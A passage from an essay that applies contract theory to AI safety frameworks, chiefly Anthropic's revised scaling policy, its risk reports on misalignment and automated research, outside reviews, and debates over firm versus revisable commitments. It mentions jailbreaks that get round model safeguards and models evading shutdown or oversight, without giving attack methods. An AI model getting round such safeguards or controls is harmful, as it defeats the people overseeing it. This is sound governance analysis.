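The thresholds are still mostly descriptions of events. A model that was dangerous only in a way nobody had listed would cross none of them, and the table would require no argument. Automated research is a partial exception, because Anthropic treats that threshold as met if the pace of AI progress doubles, or is expected to, with automation as a plausible cause. Anthropic does not have to know which techniques produced the doubling.

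In practice, these arguments are also meant to cover dangers that nobody can describe. A main claim in Anthropic's August 2026 risk report is that its models are "very unlikely" to have severe, pervasive misalignment that the company does not know about. Anthropic bases this on experience with earlier models, experiments with training processes designed to go wrong, the way it trained the current models, and tests of their behaviour. This is close to what Maskin and Tirole had in mind, because Anthropic roughly estimates the probability of a bad outcome without saying what form it would take.

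### What the arguments lack

A contract binds the parties to deliver the outcome, but most of Anthropic's table does not bind the company. The arguments are recommendations for the whole industry, and Anthropic writes that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally". It expects to satisfy the ones on known weapons and misaligned models but does not guarantee this. For automated research, which requires the most demanding argument, it says only that it broadly expects to lead the industry in safety practices. Its firmer promises depend on its competitors. One applies when Anthropic is well ahead of them. In another, it promises to match their overall level of protection if it has strong evidence that all those with highly capable models can make such arguments themselves.

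The threshold for automated research began to matter in practice in November 2026. An amended prospectus, quoted in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), discloses that Anthropic had determined that it had met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models. Under Anthropic's own recommendations, a company that has met the threshold should be able to make the strongest argument in the table, but nobody outside Anthropic can require it to do so.

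No one outside the company decides whether its argument is good enough, and GovAI noted that the risk reports still rely largely on self-reporting. Outside judgment matters more for an argument than for a list of measures, because people can disagree about whether an argument is strong but can hardly disagree about whether a company has planted fake weights. Anthropic recognises the problem and says the best solution is probably for third parties to judge the arguments of all the leading developers. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed legislation along those lines in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). He wants the law to require risk assessments, audits and evaluators embedded in the companies, which would supply some of the enforcement that the theorem assumes.

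The closest thing to a challenge so far is METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Five days later, Anthropic announced in its prospectus that it had met the threshold, although on the basis of future models. The timing alone does not show that the review had any influence. Under Maskin's procedure, a successful challenge would have led to a fine for Anthropic and automatically changed the outcome, whereas METR could only publish its opinion.

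METR at least had access to the facts. Its staff had written an earlier review of the same risk report, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), using only the company's internal version, and Anthropic could have vetoed its publication. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that by mid-October a METR team was getting employee-like access. That access brings one outsider closer to the position of the seller who knows what the good is worth. The public is much further from that position. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative.

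Access to the evidence leaves some questions open, because much of it had several plausible interpretations and researchers at both organisations were very unsure how to weigh it. In Maskin's example, both sides can see that the value is 10, whereas a safety argument is about a probability. If a company releases a model and nothing terrible happens, nobody learns whether the chance of disaster had been one in a thousand or one in twenty.

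A challenge also needs an offer that liars and honest parties would respond to differently. An AI company might have to choose between holding a model back and releasing it with full liability for any harm. Suppose a release would earn the company 10 and a disaster would cost the public 1,000. If the company believes the chance of disaster is one in a thousand, it expects to pay 1 and releases the model. If it secretly believes the chance is one in twenty, it expects to pay 50 and holds the model back, which reveals its belief. But if the company has only 100 to lose, it expects to pay just 5 even at one in twenty, so it releases the model either way and its choice reveals nothing. This problem is likely to arise with catastrophes, because the harm would probably exceed what a company can pay.

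Welfare neutrality fails too, because a developer is much like the worker with the widget. Its care makes a disaster less likely, but disasters are rare, so a careless developer will usually have the same clean record as a careful one. Evidence of care has to come from other facts, such as who could access the weights or whether staff read the alerts from their monitors. Some of that evidence still matters when the developer decides what to do next, and a reviewer may be able to elicit it. The rest, like the colour of the widget, has no bearing on later decisions, and drafters who do not ask for it in advance may never get it.

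Listing specific controls is therefore useful even to people who prefer to promise outcomes, and Anthropic still lists some. It says it will maintain protections against known kinds of weapons that are at least as strong as its current ones, including filters on what the models produce and rewards for people who find ways around them. It also plans to keep central logs of all critical development work and use AI to search them for signs of trouble.

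## The view that safety commitments should stay easy to revise

Anthropic stopped listing controls for future models because it doubted that it could choose the right ones years ahead. Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3 of the company's policy, has a similar doubt about binding commitments in general. In his February 2026 post, he calls a rigid commitment a "double-edged sword" because it makes it harder for the company to do the wrong thing later if the people who wrote it anticipated the future well, but harder to do the right thing if they did not.

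Karnofsky was answering people who want AI companies to bind themselves as tightly as possible because they expect the companies to behave badly when it matters. He accepts that vague policies leave room for motivated reasoning, but argues that a bad commitment harms safety as well as business. It takes up the time of safety staff, who do much of the work of complying. People who find a rule unreasonable tend to follow its letter and neglect its spirit, and burdensome rules with little benefit can turn people against safety measures generally. He still wants it to be "hard to change good policies for bad reasons".

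### When binding is worthwhile

A simple rule captures the argument. Let q be the probability that the text fits what happens. If it fits, binding gains G, because it stops the company from doing something harmful. If it does not fit, binding loses L. A company should then bind itself only if

qG > (1 − q)L, or equivalently q > L / (G + L).

If G is 10 and L is 30, a binding commitment is worthwhile only when q exceeds 0.75. It gains 2 on average when q is 0.8 and loses 6 when q is 0.6. These numbers are illustrative, and nobody has measured the real ones. Someone who thinks companies nearly always misuse their freedom might put G at 90 and keep L at 30, and would then want a binding commitment whenever q exceeded 0.25.

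A third option is a commitment that the company can revise with some effort. Suppose the chance to revise cuts the loss from 30 to 6, but also cuts the gain from 10 to 6, because the company will sometimes weaken a good rule. The revisable commitment is then worth having if q is above 0.5, and the firm one is better only if q is above about 0.86. Karnofsky's position is close to this. He wants revision to take some effort, but less than it took him to get version 3, which appeared a year after he began pushing for it.

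The rule can lead to different answers for different clauses. Karnofsky thinks that lists of safeguards make sense where people understand a danger fairly well, as with the protections Anthropic already runs, but much less sense for abilities no model yet has. He also thinks that pausing unilaterally could be right in some circumstances, which he describes in a private document. But in contract theory terms, these circumstances are an indescribable contingency, because he has "very low confidence" that he could turn them into robust conditions. They depend on the political climate and on who would find the evidence of danger persuasive.

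One weakness of the rule is that the company itself estimates q. A low estimate frees it from costly promises, so it has a commercial reason to understate its foresight.

### The evidence from inside Anthropic

Karnofsky's best example of a useful commitment concerns jailbreaks, which are prompts that get round a model's safeguards. He believes that without something very like the policy, Anthropic would not have made its models as resistant as they are to jailbreaks aimed at chemical and biological weapons. The work required good filters, which engineers had to build into the company's products and keep cheap to run. Other staff had to deal with customers whose harmless requests were blocked, rule on requests for exemptions, and get partner companies to run the same filters. These people had different managers and priorities, and the policy made clear to all of them that the company wanted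 this done. Karnofsky considers the result only a partial success because he is unsure that the goal deserved so much effort.

Supporters of firm commitments could cite this example as evidence for their view, since it happened under the older, stricter policy. Karnofsky replies that the pressure came mostly from everyone knowing that leadership had publicly declared the goal, and that the threat of halting development added little. Because the old policy contained both the declaration and the threat, the episode doesn't show which of them created the pressure.

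Karnofsky calls the policy's record on security mixed. It led Anthropic to work hard to limit how much data can leave its network, which makes it harder to steal a model's weights. He thinks this was a reasonable bet but worries that the company neglected many dull improvements that would have protected it against a wider range of attacks. Staff also disagreed about what the policy required. Some thought the company had to stop even skilled employees with authorised access from stealing the weights, which he considers unrealistic in the time available. Others assumed a lower standard, which he thinks Anthropic probably met without the new limits.

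The requirements for more capable models caused worse problems. People generally took the old policy to mean that Anthropic would have to protect those models' weights from state-backed attackers. The company's leaders thought they were reasonably likely to have such models within two years. Karnofsky saw no plausible way to build that protection in time, short of pausing development, perhaps for years, or slowing it almost as much. Staff could either pursue plans that were unlikely to work or improve security gradually and hope that the requirement would not apply soon.

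The requirements also put pressure on the company's own assessments. If Anthropic had found that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds, it would have had to pause or slow down, which Karnofsky thinks would have done the public little good. He felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to find that models lacked the relevant abilities, although he does not think the company made any unreasonable calls. This is a serious objection to the old policy, because a threshold is of little use if the people applying it are under strong pressure not to find that a model has crossed it. But the pressure arose because Anthropic itself decided whether it had to pause. It could have let outsiders decide and kept the requirement to pause or slow down.

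Karnofsky's last piece of evidence is the "grey zone", in which a company cannot show whether a risk is low or high. In May 2025 Anthropic activated stronger safeguards because it could no longer make a good case that the risk from weapons advice was low. More than nine months later, after a randomised trial, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. Anthropic explained in its announcement of version 3 that its models now pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, and that laboratory studies are so slow that more powerful models are available by the time the results are in. Karnofsky argues that a company that paused alone in the grey zone would look alarmist and convince nobody.

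Automated research raised the same difficulty. In February 2026 Anthropic judged that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold then in force, but conceded that ruling out that it had required assessments "more subjective than we would like". The company still published a report on the model's potential for sabotage.

The grey zone is a strong objection to rules that require safeguards only after danger is proven, but a weaker objection to firm rules in general, because a rule can instead require safeguards whenever a company cannot show that the risk is low. Anthropic acted on that principle in May 2025.

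### Public goals in place of some commitments

Karnofsky concludes that a goal motivates people best when it is ambitious but achievable. He compares this to running five kilometres, which he would do faster if he were trying to beat his own record than the world record. The old requirements were based more on what would make the risk low than on whether the company could meet them.

Version 3 therefore requires a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a published list of goals for security, safeguards, alignment and policy, most with target dates. Anthropic calls them "not hard commitments but rather public goals" and promises to grade its progress openly. It may change the goals, though it will "strive to avoid" lowering one simply because it could not meet it. Each risk report must discuss changes to the Roadmap and any goals the company missed. Missing a goal does not stop a model's release. Karnofsky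 expects the pressure to meet goals to come from public embarrassment, annoyed leaders and performance reviews.

The Roadmap, which Anthropic (2026) last updated on 19 October, includes a dated log with twelve entries since April. Anthropic's *Previous goals* (2026) preserves the old wording. Together, the two documents show what happened to four of the goals.

| Goal | Target date | Outcome | Reason given |
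|---|---|---|---|
| Find jailbreaks better than the outsiders who earn rewards for them | 1 January 2027 | Completed on 6 October 2026 | An automated system matched or beat the best human entry in all 24 comparisons |
| List what an extremely secure research environment would need | 15 May 2026 | Postponed on 5 May to 30 September, then "broadly achieved" | Staff were needed for more general security work |
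| Set a new goal on how long to keep customer data, or announce that there would be none | 11 May 2026 | Announced on 5 May that there would be none | A large project was already under way |
| Check that Claude's training and behaviour match its published constitution | 1 October 2026 | Retired on 19 October | The company is reconsidering which alignment goals are effective |

The jailbreak goal supports Karnofsky, since Anthropic reached it almost three months early without any threat of a pause. The constitution goal is harder to judge. Anthropic had done much of what it promised, but it had tested its arguments about alignment less extensively than it intended. It had also stopped routinely checking a sample of its training data against the constitution, because the check found nothing that existing reviews had missed. Dropping the check may be a sensible use of staff time, but it removes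 one way of noticing future problems. Readers can see the change and the reasons for it, but they cannot easily tell whether the company was learning, falling short, or some of both.

The Roadmap also shows a drawback of replacing commitments with goals. Anthropic expected to achieve most of its goals by the time its models could automate or dramatically speed up research, which it thought plausible as soon as early 2027. It announced in November that it had met its threshold for automated research, but two of the goals, central records of all critical development work and fully automated investigation of attacks, were not due until 1 January. A firm rule could have made the company wait until both were in place.

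### Contracts as reference points

Contract theory can help explain why revising a policy causes so much resentment. In *Contracts as Reference Points*, Hart and Moore (2008) argued that a contract shapes what each party feels entitled to. A party who receives less than that will do what the contract literally requires and hold back on the rest, which Hart and Moore call "shading". For example, a wedding caterer who feels underpaid may skimp on the cake's ingredients, and no court can do much about it.

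Suppose a service is worth 100 to a buyer and costs the seller nothing. If they leave the price open, the buyer feels entitled to pay 0 and the seller feels entitled to receive 100. If they later settle on 60, the buyer has a grievance of 60 and the seller has one of 40. If each retaliates by doing damage worth a fifth of their grievance, they lose 20 between them, and they would lose the same amount at any other price. If they instead fix the price at the start, when competition from other buyers and sellers shows what is reasonable, they have nothing to argue about and avoid the loss.

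But a fixed price can prevent a worthwhile trade if circumstances change. In another of Hart and Moore's examples, there are three possibilities:

| | Value to buyer | Cost to seller |
|---|---|---|
| Case A | 9 | 0 |
| Case B | 20 | 10 |
| Case C | 20 | 0 |

At a fixed price of 9, the seller refuses to trade in case B, so the parties lose a gain of 10. If the contract allows any price from 9 to 10, they trade in every case, but in case C they quarrel over the extra 1. If each party shades by half of any grievance and case C has a probability of 0.9, the flexible contract is better than the fixed price only if case B has a probability above 0.045. Karnofsky's rule makes a similar comparison, between the harm a rigid text does when it fits badly and the harm flexibility does when the rigid text would have fitted well.

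Hart and Moore add that much of their analysis applies to agreements that are not legally binding, so their theory carries over to safety frameworks more easily than results that depend on an enforcer. Karnofsky complains that people treated Anthropic's first policy as a "sacred cow", although he had always thought of it as a first version. Many readers saw the policy as a promise to pause, and compared with that promise, any loosening looked like a loss, whatever its merits. He says he would have pushed for a far less ambitious first version if he had expected this reaction.

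Karnofsky, however, explains grudging compliance in nearly the opposite way from Hart and Moore. He thinks people stick to the letter of a rule because it is too rigid, while Hart and Moore think they do so because the contract left too much open. Both can be right, because Hart and Moore's rigid terms work only if the parties accept them as fair. An experiment in *Contracts as Reference Points* (Fehr, Hart and Zehnder, 2008) supports this. Rigid contracts led to much less shading than flexible ones, and participants often chose them even though they ruled out some trades. The results suggested that the terms seemed legitimate because competition had set them beforehand. A safety rule that staff find arbitrary lacks this legitimacy.

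### Gaps left on purpose

Parties sometimes leave out events that they could easily have described. Halonen-Akatwijuka and Hart (2013), in *More is Less*, explain why with the example of a nanny who works on weekdays until five o'clock for $15 an hour. Her employers could promise her $30 an hour when they get home late. But if they later need her on a weekend, she may think the proper rate is $30 while they think it is $15. Without the late fee, they might have agreed on a rate easily.

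Whether a gap in a contract helps depends on how similar the parties' ideas of fairness are. Suppose a change to the contract would produce a gain of 100. The buyer and seller each think they deserve 60% of it, they split it equally, and each shades by half of the resulting grievance. Together they lose 10. If each thinks they deserve 90%, they lose 40. Halonen-Akatwijuka and Hart found that a gap can be better when the parties' views are close, because an extra clause would give them something new to disagree about. When their views are far apart, they would quarrel anyway, so they do better to write down whatever they can.

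In 2023, Anthropic described the safeguards for its second and third safety levels in detail and intentionally left the later levels largely undefined. But readers could see what the earlier levels required, and they expected the later ones to be stricter. When Anthropic revised the policy in 2026, it considered defining the later levels in a way that would be easy to satisfy, but decided that this would undermine the policy's intended spirit. By then, readers' expectations had left Anthropic much less freedom to define those levels than a gap in a policy normally would.

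General wording is one way to avoid this problem. Companies that agree to buy another business often reserve the right to withdraw after a "material adverse change". They do not list the changes that would count, so no listed event becomes the standard for judging others. Version 3's requirement of a "strong argument" is similarly general.

### Where the theory favours firm terms

Hart and Moore recommend fixing the terms on which the parties' interests conflict most and leaving more freedom on the others. An employment contract, for instance, fixes the wage and lets the employer choose the tasks. In a safety framework, the choice of technical safeguards is like the choice of tasks, since the public wants the model weights to be secure but has little reason to care which controls protect them. The amount of risk a company may take for commercial gain is more like the wage. The theory therefore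 supports freedom to change the safeguards more than freedom to change the acceptable risk or what the company must do if it exceeds that risk. Version 3 loosened both. The comparison is imperfect, though, because a wage mainly moves money between the parties, whereas a badly timed pause could do harm.

Hart and Moore also doubt that a contract can be firm and also open to revision whenever the parties need it. If the seller can get the price raised from 9 to 10 in case B, she will expect 10 in case C as well, and the contract might as well have allowed a price of 9 to 10 from the start. Similarly, employees who know that the company readily lowers its safety goals may stop treating them as fixed, and the goals will then no longer motivate them in the way Karnofsky values. Karnofsky's answer is that people should judge each revision on its merits. Hart and Moore note that courts do something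 similar when they accept a higher price because the seller's costs have risen. But a court can check a seller's costs more easily than the public can check an AI company's reasons for changing a goal.

The case for deliberate gaps is weaker for a framework than for a contract. A nanny whose contract doesn't set a weekend rate can refuse to work at the weekend if she dislikes the rate offered, but the people a framework protects have no say in how the company fills a gap. They may also disagree sharply with the company about how much danger its products justify. When views differ that much, Halonen-Akatwijuka and Hart's result favours writing a clause to fill the gap.

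## The view that safety commitments should stay firm despite gaps

Supporters of firm commitments can accept Karnofsky's premise that nobody could have chosen the right safeguards years in advance. But they see it as a reason for a company to promise to avoid certain actions, because an unforeseen danger is likely to appear just when competition discourages caution.

### Silence as a reason for caution

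*Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence* reviews the frameworks that five developers had in early 2025. Collman, Rogero and Brewer wrote it for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the dangers of advanced AI, though the views are their own. They compare a developer to someone walking into a minefield, who has to avoid the mines they can detect, get better at detecting mines, and avoid the ones they cannot yet detect. They found that most of the frameworks attempted the first task and some the second, but the third was largely absent.

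OpenAI came closer than most to acknowledging the problem when it promised in its 2023 framework to look for unknown categories of catastrophic risk and track them "as they emerge". Collman and colleagues reply that this may be too late, because an unknown risk can cause harm before anyone identifies it, just as a scorpion can kill an explorer who does not know scorpions exist.

Supporters of firm commitments also point out that a model's abilities tend to improve together. If a model has crossed its developer's threshold for biological weapons, it may well have crossed other dangerous thresholds that nobody listed, and adding filters against weapons advice won't address those. Crossing a listed threshold is therefore some evidence of unlisted dangers, which gives the developer reason to respond with more than the matching safeguard.

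Developers are also more likely to catch testing errors that overstate a model's danger than errors that understate it. Staff can investigate and overrule a false alarm, as OpenAI's 2023 framework allowed, but nobody has a reason to recheck a result that wrongly clears a model. Developers will therefore tend to underestimate risk unless they leave a margin for the errors they miss.

Anthropic's 2025 policy illustrates the overconfidence that the article's title refers to. The company wrote that it did not understand highly persuasive models well enough to include them in its commitments, yet it also promised a compelling case that no threat model it had left out carried a substantial risk. Collman and colleagues argue that a company can leave persuasion out if it can show that the risk is small, but not because it does not understand the risk.

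Since dangers may be unforeseen, a framework should demand more caution in cases it does not cover, but only if too much caution is easier to correct than too little. A company that holds back a harmless model for six months can release it afterwards, but nobody can undo an epidemic. Anthropic answers that delay can also do lasting damage if less careful developers take the lead in the meantime. The disagreement therefore depends partly on how bad it would be for the company to fall behind, a question on which the company is not impartial.

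Some of these objections date from 2023, when the first frameworks appeared. A critic who worked on AI standards compared them that year with ordinary risk management, in which a company has to show that its risks are acceptable and ignorance counts against it. Anthropic had called some outcomes "unlikely" without saying whether it meant one chance in ten or one in a thousand. The critic also attacked the idea that a careful company might race ahead to stop a careless one, because every company considers itself the careful one.

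Part of that critique is out of date. Anthropic now publishes overall risk assessments, and its Long-Term Benefit Trust can request outside reviews of them. But the exception for careless competitors has become broader. According to GovAI, the first version limited it to an "extreme emergency", while the second applied it whenever a competitor was about to pass one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards. In version 3, most of the stronger promises depend on what competitors do.

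### Promises that people relied on

In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a post from April 2026, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz accuses Anthropic of breaking promises that people had relied on. He credits the company for announcing the change before it had to act on it. He writes that essentially nobody wants Anthropic to keep its old commitments just because it made them, even if that leads to a senseless pause. But he argues that the company benefited from the promises and should face consequences for breaking them, whether or not breaking them was right.

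His evidence includes the recollections of Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong. Habryka says Anthropic employees told him more than a dozen times that the policy "binds them to a mast". Private conversations are hard to check, but Drake Thomas, an Anthropic employee who prefers version 3, agreed that the first version and many employees' statements in 2023 and 2024 had made the commitments look far more ironclad than version 3 does. He thought this showed poor judgement. He also accepted that the policy had played some role in recruiting people worried about safety.

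Karnofsky treats the angry reaction as a sign that readers had misunderstood a policy that was always open to revision. Mowshowitz thinks the prospect of anger enforced the policy, so a company that stops making commitments to avoid anger also loses that pressure. He expects Anthropic to invest less in precautions now that it no longer has to stop if it lacks them. He thinks public goals help, but only weakly once a company has decided it would rather do something else.

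Mowshowitz writes in his second post, *Dive Into The Details*, that "maximum flexibility means requiring maximum trust". He adds that even readers who trust Anthropic to judge whether its own safety argument is strong may not trust OpenAI, Google, Meta or xAI to judge theirs. This matters because Anthropic presents the requirement for a strong argument as a standard for the whole industry.

Sophie Williams and Jonas Freund, in their GovAI analysis, worry about the effect on those other companies, many of which modelled their frameworks on Anthropic's. If Anthropic treats its promise to pause as unrealistic, these companies can use that as an excuse to drop similar promises without adopting the risk reports and Roadmap that Anthropic introduced to compensate. Iowa Public Radio's *Left to self-police, AI companies weaken safety commitments, study finds* (2026) reported in July that a third-party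 review had found leading companies quietly backing away from some safety protocols, though this does not show that Anthropic's change was the cause.

Williams and Freund also think a pause would have been a credible signal of danger, because a company gives up a lot by pausing. A report that admits to an unacceptable risk and then justifies going ahead is unlikely to cause the same alarm. They still came to view version 3 favourably on balance, because they had never thought a pause likely and would rather a company were honest about its constraints than leave in place a promise it will not honour. Their reasoning is a fair objection to the old pause commitment, but not to firm commitments that a company can realistically keep. They suggest a few of these, such as minimum staffing for the Roadmap's goals and board approval before releasing models above a certain level of ability.

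### Contracts that rule out but do not rule in

A commitment can be firm without specifying what the company must do. Hart and Moore (2004), in *Agreeing Now to Agree Later*, treat a contract as a list of possible outcomes. The parties promise not to consider anything off the list and later bargain freely over what is on it, so the contract rules some outcomes out but does not "rule in" any of the others. For example, a concert promoter and a pianist might fix her fee and settle the programme nearer the date.

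A long list makes it more likely that something on it will suit the circumstances. But it also leaves more to bargain over, which can hurt a party who has to spend money beforehand. Suppose a part is worth 20 to a buyer and costs the seller either 10 or 16 to make, with equal probability. The buyer must invest before anyone knows the cost.

- **If the contract fixes the price at 10**, the seller supplies the part only when it costs 10. The buyer then gains 10, for an average of 5.
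- **If the contract allows any price from 10 to 16**, they always trade. When the part costs 10, they split the gain equally at a price of 15, and when it costs 16, the price is 16. The buyer gains 5 or 4, for an average of 4.5.

The flexible contract produces an average joint gain of 7 before subtracting the investment, compared with 5 for the fixed price. But a buyer who has to invest 4.8 will do so only at the fixed price. If the investment is 3, the buyer will make it under either contract, so the flexible one is better.

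People who relied on Anthropic's policy were in a similar position to this buyer. Someone who took a job at the company because of its promise to pause had to decide before learning how firm the promise was. But the example supports firmness only where such reliance matters. Hart and Moore conclude that a contract should leave an outcome open only if there is real uncertainty about what should happen, and should exclude whatever the parties already know they will not want.

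The same idea applies to a safety framework. Suppose a developer has trained a model that worries its staff for reasons nobody foresaw. Years earlier, the drafters ruled out two actions for any model the company could not show to be safe, and left three open (the numbers are invented). They did not know whether the danger would come from outsiders misusing the model or from the model's own behaviour.

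| Action | Under the framework | Company's gain | Public harm if outsiders misuse the model | Public harm if the model misbehaves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Publish the model's weights | Ruled out | 12 | 60 | 60 |
| Sell access to everyone | Ruled out | 10 | 40 | 20 |
| Give a few partners limited access | Open | 6 | 10 | 3 |
| Use it only inside the company | Open | 4 | 1 | 12 |
| Keep it switched off | Open | 0 | 0 | 0 |

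Without the exclusions, a developer that cared only about its own gain would publish the weights, for a net loss of 48. With them, it would give access to partners, for a net loss of 4 if the danger is misuse and a net gain of 3 if it is misbehaviour. A developer that chose well among the three permitted actions would produce a net gain of 3 in either case. If the drafters had instead required one action, such as internal use, the result would have been a net gain of 3 if the danger was misuse and a net loss of 8 if it was misbehaviour.

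The drafters prevented most of the harm without knowing what the danger would be, because they only had to know that two actions would be bad in either case. But ruling out those actions does not make the developer choose well among the rest. The developer also chooses alone, whereas the parties in Hart and Moore's model bargain.

Their model also assumes that the parties can commit not to renegotiate. Hart and Moore admit that this is a strong assumption, since courts usually enforce a revised contract. They defend it partly on grounds of reputation. If the pianist demands another $5,000 to change the programme, and nothing has made the new music harder for her, the promoter will regard this as extortion and refuse. An AI company needs nobody's consent to remove an exclusion, so the exclusion binds it only to the extent that it expects a bad reaction to the removal. This is one reason to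 take Mowshowitz's point about anger seriously, and also to prefer short, plain prohibitions, because outsiders can more easily see that a company has deleted one than that it has begun to accept weaker arguments.

### Allowing for misused discretion

The break-even rule for binding commitments, q > L / (G + L), assumes that a company uses its freedom well whenever the text turns out not to fit. Suppose it does so only a fraction d of the time, and otherwise does no better than if it had followed the text. Staying free then avoids an average loss of dL instead of L, and a binding commitment is worthwhile if

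qG > (1 − q)dL, or equivalently q > dL / (G + dL).

With G at 10 and L at 30 as before, a company that uses its discretion well half the time avoids a loss of only 15, so the required q falls from 0.75 to 15 / 25, or 0.6. If it does so only a fifth of the time, the required q falls to 0.375.

This adjustment is probably too small, because it holds G fixed. A company that misuses its freedom when the text is wrong is likely to misuse it when the text is right too, which makes binding more valuable. If G were 20 and d were 0.5, the required q would be about 0.43.

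Nobody has a good estimate of d. Mowshowitz, a critic of Anthropic, credits the company with standing by its beliefs in a dispute with the US Department of War, and he has more hope for a stand a company takes now than for one it promises to take later. That is evidence for discretion. But Chris Painter of METR told *Time* that without fixed thresholds, danger might rise slowly, with no single moment that sets off alarms. In that case even conscientious people could misuse their discretion, because each step would look like a small extension of the last.

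### When the list of prohibitions is wrong

Karnofsky's side can reply that writing a list of prohibitions also requires drafters to predict the future. A rule against giving outsiders any model that can break into major operating systems would have kept Claude Mythos Preview from all of Anthropic's partners, including any who could have used it to find and fix flaws.

A fixed term can be worth having even if it is always slightly wrong. In Hart and Moore's main example, the best programme for a concert will turn out to be either Bach or Shostakovich, for a joint gain of 10. Mozart would produce a joint gain of 8 in both cases. If the contract leaves the music open, the pianist can hold out for pieces that are easier for her, and the fee has to be 12.5 for the two to settle on the best programme. The promoter then gains 7.5. If they fix Mozart at a fee of 9, the promoter gains 8. A promoter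 who has to spend 7.8 on publicity would therefore go ahead with the Mozart contract but not with the open one. With different numbers, the fixed programme wastes so much that the promoter prefers to leave the music open.

Prohibitions against giving up the means of correcting a mistake are the least likely to be wrong, because they are useful whatever the mistake turns out to be. A company might promise never to publish the weights of a model it does not yet understand, since it could not get them back, or never to run a model that it has no reliable way to stop. It might also promise to remain able to pause. In its first policy, Anthropic promised to manage its plans and finances so that it could afford a pause, but Collman and colleagues point out that it later removed this promise. Mowshowitz wants a hard commitment to keep the physical ability to pause. In Hart and Moore's model, a party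 can always refuse to trade, but a developer can always refuse to go ahead only if it has kept itself able to stop.

Prohibitions on the company's own conduct are also fairly safe, because drafters know much more about how companies behave under pressure than about what future models will do. Drafters can, for example, forbid staff to hide a test result from the board, or forbid the company to loosen a rule while a model that would break it awaits release.

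Prohibitions that name a test score, a technique or a level of ability are more likely to fail, as Anthropic found when many models met the literal wording of its threshold for novel weapons. A promise to stop whatever competitors do has a different weakness, because what a developer gives up by keeping it depends on those competitors. Amodei would address this with legislation that sets the same limit for every developer it covers. In November 2026 he called a pause infeasible and undesirable, but proposed legal speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their own successors. He also wrote that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely, but outsiders can't check when that condition has been met.

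## Whether promises about outcomes survive renegotiation and private information

Maskin's challenge procedure relies on a penalty that both parties would rather cancel. In the example where the good was worth 10 to the buyer and cost the seller 3, an honest buyer ended up with 3. A challenge cost her 5, and if it failed, the seller paid 10 to an outsider.

Suppose a lying buyer turns down the seller's test offer, so that a justified challenge fails. The seller now owes 10 to a third party. Before he pays, the two of them agree to cancel the penalty, and he gives her 5 instead. They then make the trade, which is still worthwhile, and split the gain of 7. The buyer has paid a fine of 5, received 5 from the seller and gained 3.5 from the trade, so she ends up with 3.5, more than she would have earned by telling the truth. Maskin accepts that, in general, it is hard to punish one party without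 rewarding the other if they can rewrite their contract.

### When there are many possible goods

Hart and Moore (1998), in *Foundations of Incomplete Contracts*, and Segal (1999) used this difficulty to defend the idea that contracts are incomplete. In their models, any of many goods could turn out to be the right one, the parties care only about their average earnings, and nothing can stop them from renegotiating. When there are enough possibilities, the best contract does no better than no contract.

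A simplified example shows why the number of goods matters. A seller can spend 1.2 on research that cuts the cost of making the right good from 4 to 2. The good is worth 10 to the buyer. Without a contract, they split the gain from trade equally later, so the research raises the seller's share from 3 to 4. He does not do the research because it costs him more than the 1 he would gain.

A contract that named the good and its price would let him keep the whole saving of 2. But nobody can name the good in advance, and a court cannot tell afterwards which good was the right one. Suppose the contract instead picks one of n candidates at random and orders the seller to supply it at a fixed price. If it picks the right one, he keeps the 2. If it picks a wrong one, which his research did nothing to make cheaper, the parties renegotiate and switch to the right one, and he gets only half the saving.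 On average the research earns him

2 × 1/n + 1 × (1 − 1/n) = 1 + 1/n.

This is 1.5 with two candidates, and he does the research, but with ten it is 1.1 and he doesn't. With a thousand it is almost exactly what he would earn without a contract. Segal, Hart and Moore considered every contract the parties could write, including those with announcements and challenges, and found the same limit.

Hart came to doubt the defence. In his Nobel lecture, *Incomplete Contracts and Control*, Hart (2017) did not "feel very comfortable" assuming that both parties are indifferent to risk, cannot involve a third party, and can always renegotiate once the contract's procedures are over. He was also struck that, eighteen years after Maskin and Tirole's paper, he knew of nobody who had used such a procedure. Some economists blame judges for this, but Hart thought that clever judges would have learned to enforce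 the procedures if they worked. He concluded that people who write contracts are not fully rational.

A safety framework is more exposed to this objection than a contract, because its author doesn't have to renegotiate. The seller in the first example had to pay the buyer to agree to cancel the penalty, whereas a developer can delete a penalty from its own policy without paying anyone. A law could be harder to undo if it sent the fine to the state, because the developer and its challenger could not then cancel the fine by agreement. The assumption that no third party takes part would no longer hold.

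### Maskin's coin toss

Maskin proposes replacing the penalty with a large bet between the seller and the buyer on a coin toss. The buyer gains nothing from the bet on average, so she has no reason to make a justified challenge fail.

The toss deters a seller from making false challenges only if he dislikes risk. Suppose he has 100 and his satisfaction is the square root of his wealth. A toss for 60 leaves him with either 160 or 40, so his average satisfaction is (√160 + √40) / 2, or about 9.49. That is the square root of 90, so the toss is as bad for him as a certain loss of 10. A seller who was indifferent to risk would not mind the toss, and he would challenge honest buyers to collect the fine of 5.

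The parties must not have time to call off the toss after the challenge fails. Maskin suggests a computer that draws the result as soon as the buyer presses the key for her choice. They could still call it off beforehand. But a seller who has made a false challenge would have to pay for the buyer's consent, and the price rises with the size of the bet. After a justified challenge, nobody expects the toss to take place, and the seller would veto any attempt to remove it because it keeps the buyer honest. (He also has to improve his test offer, since a buyer who turns it down can bargain for the good later. In the example, trade at 6 would work and trade at 8 would not.)

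This reply does not apply to a framework because it relies on the challenger's veto, and an outside evaluator who accuses a developer of understating a danger has no veto over the developer's policy. The evaluator is also usually a small nonprofit, so it would fear a large bet much more than the developer would. If it was only fairly sure of its case, it might keep quiet even if it was right.

### Unequal knowledge at the start

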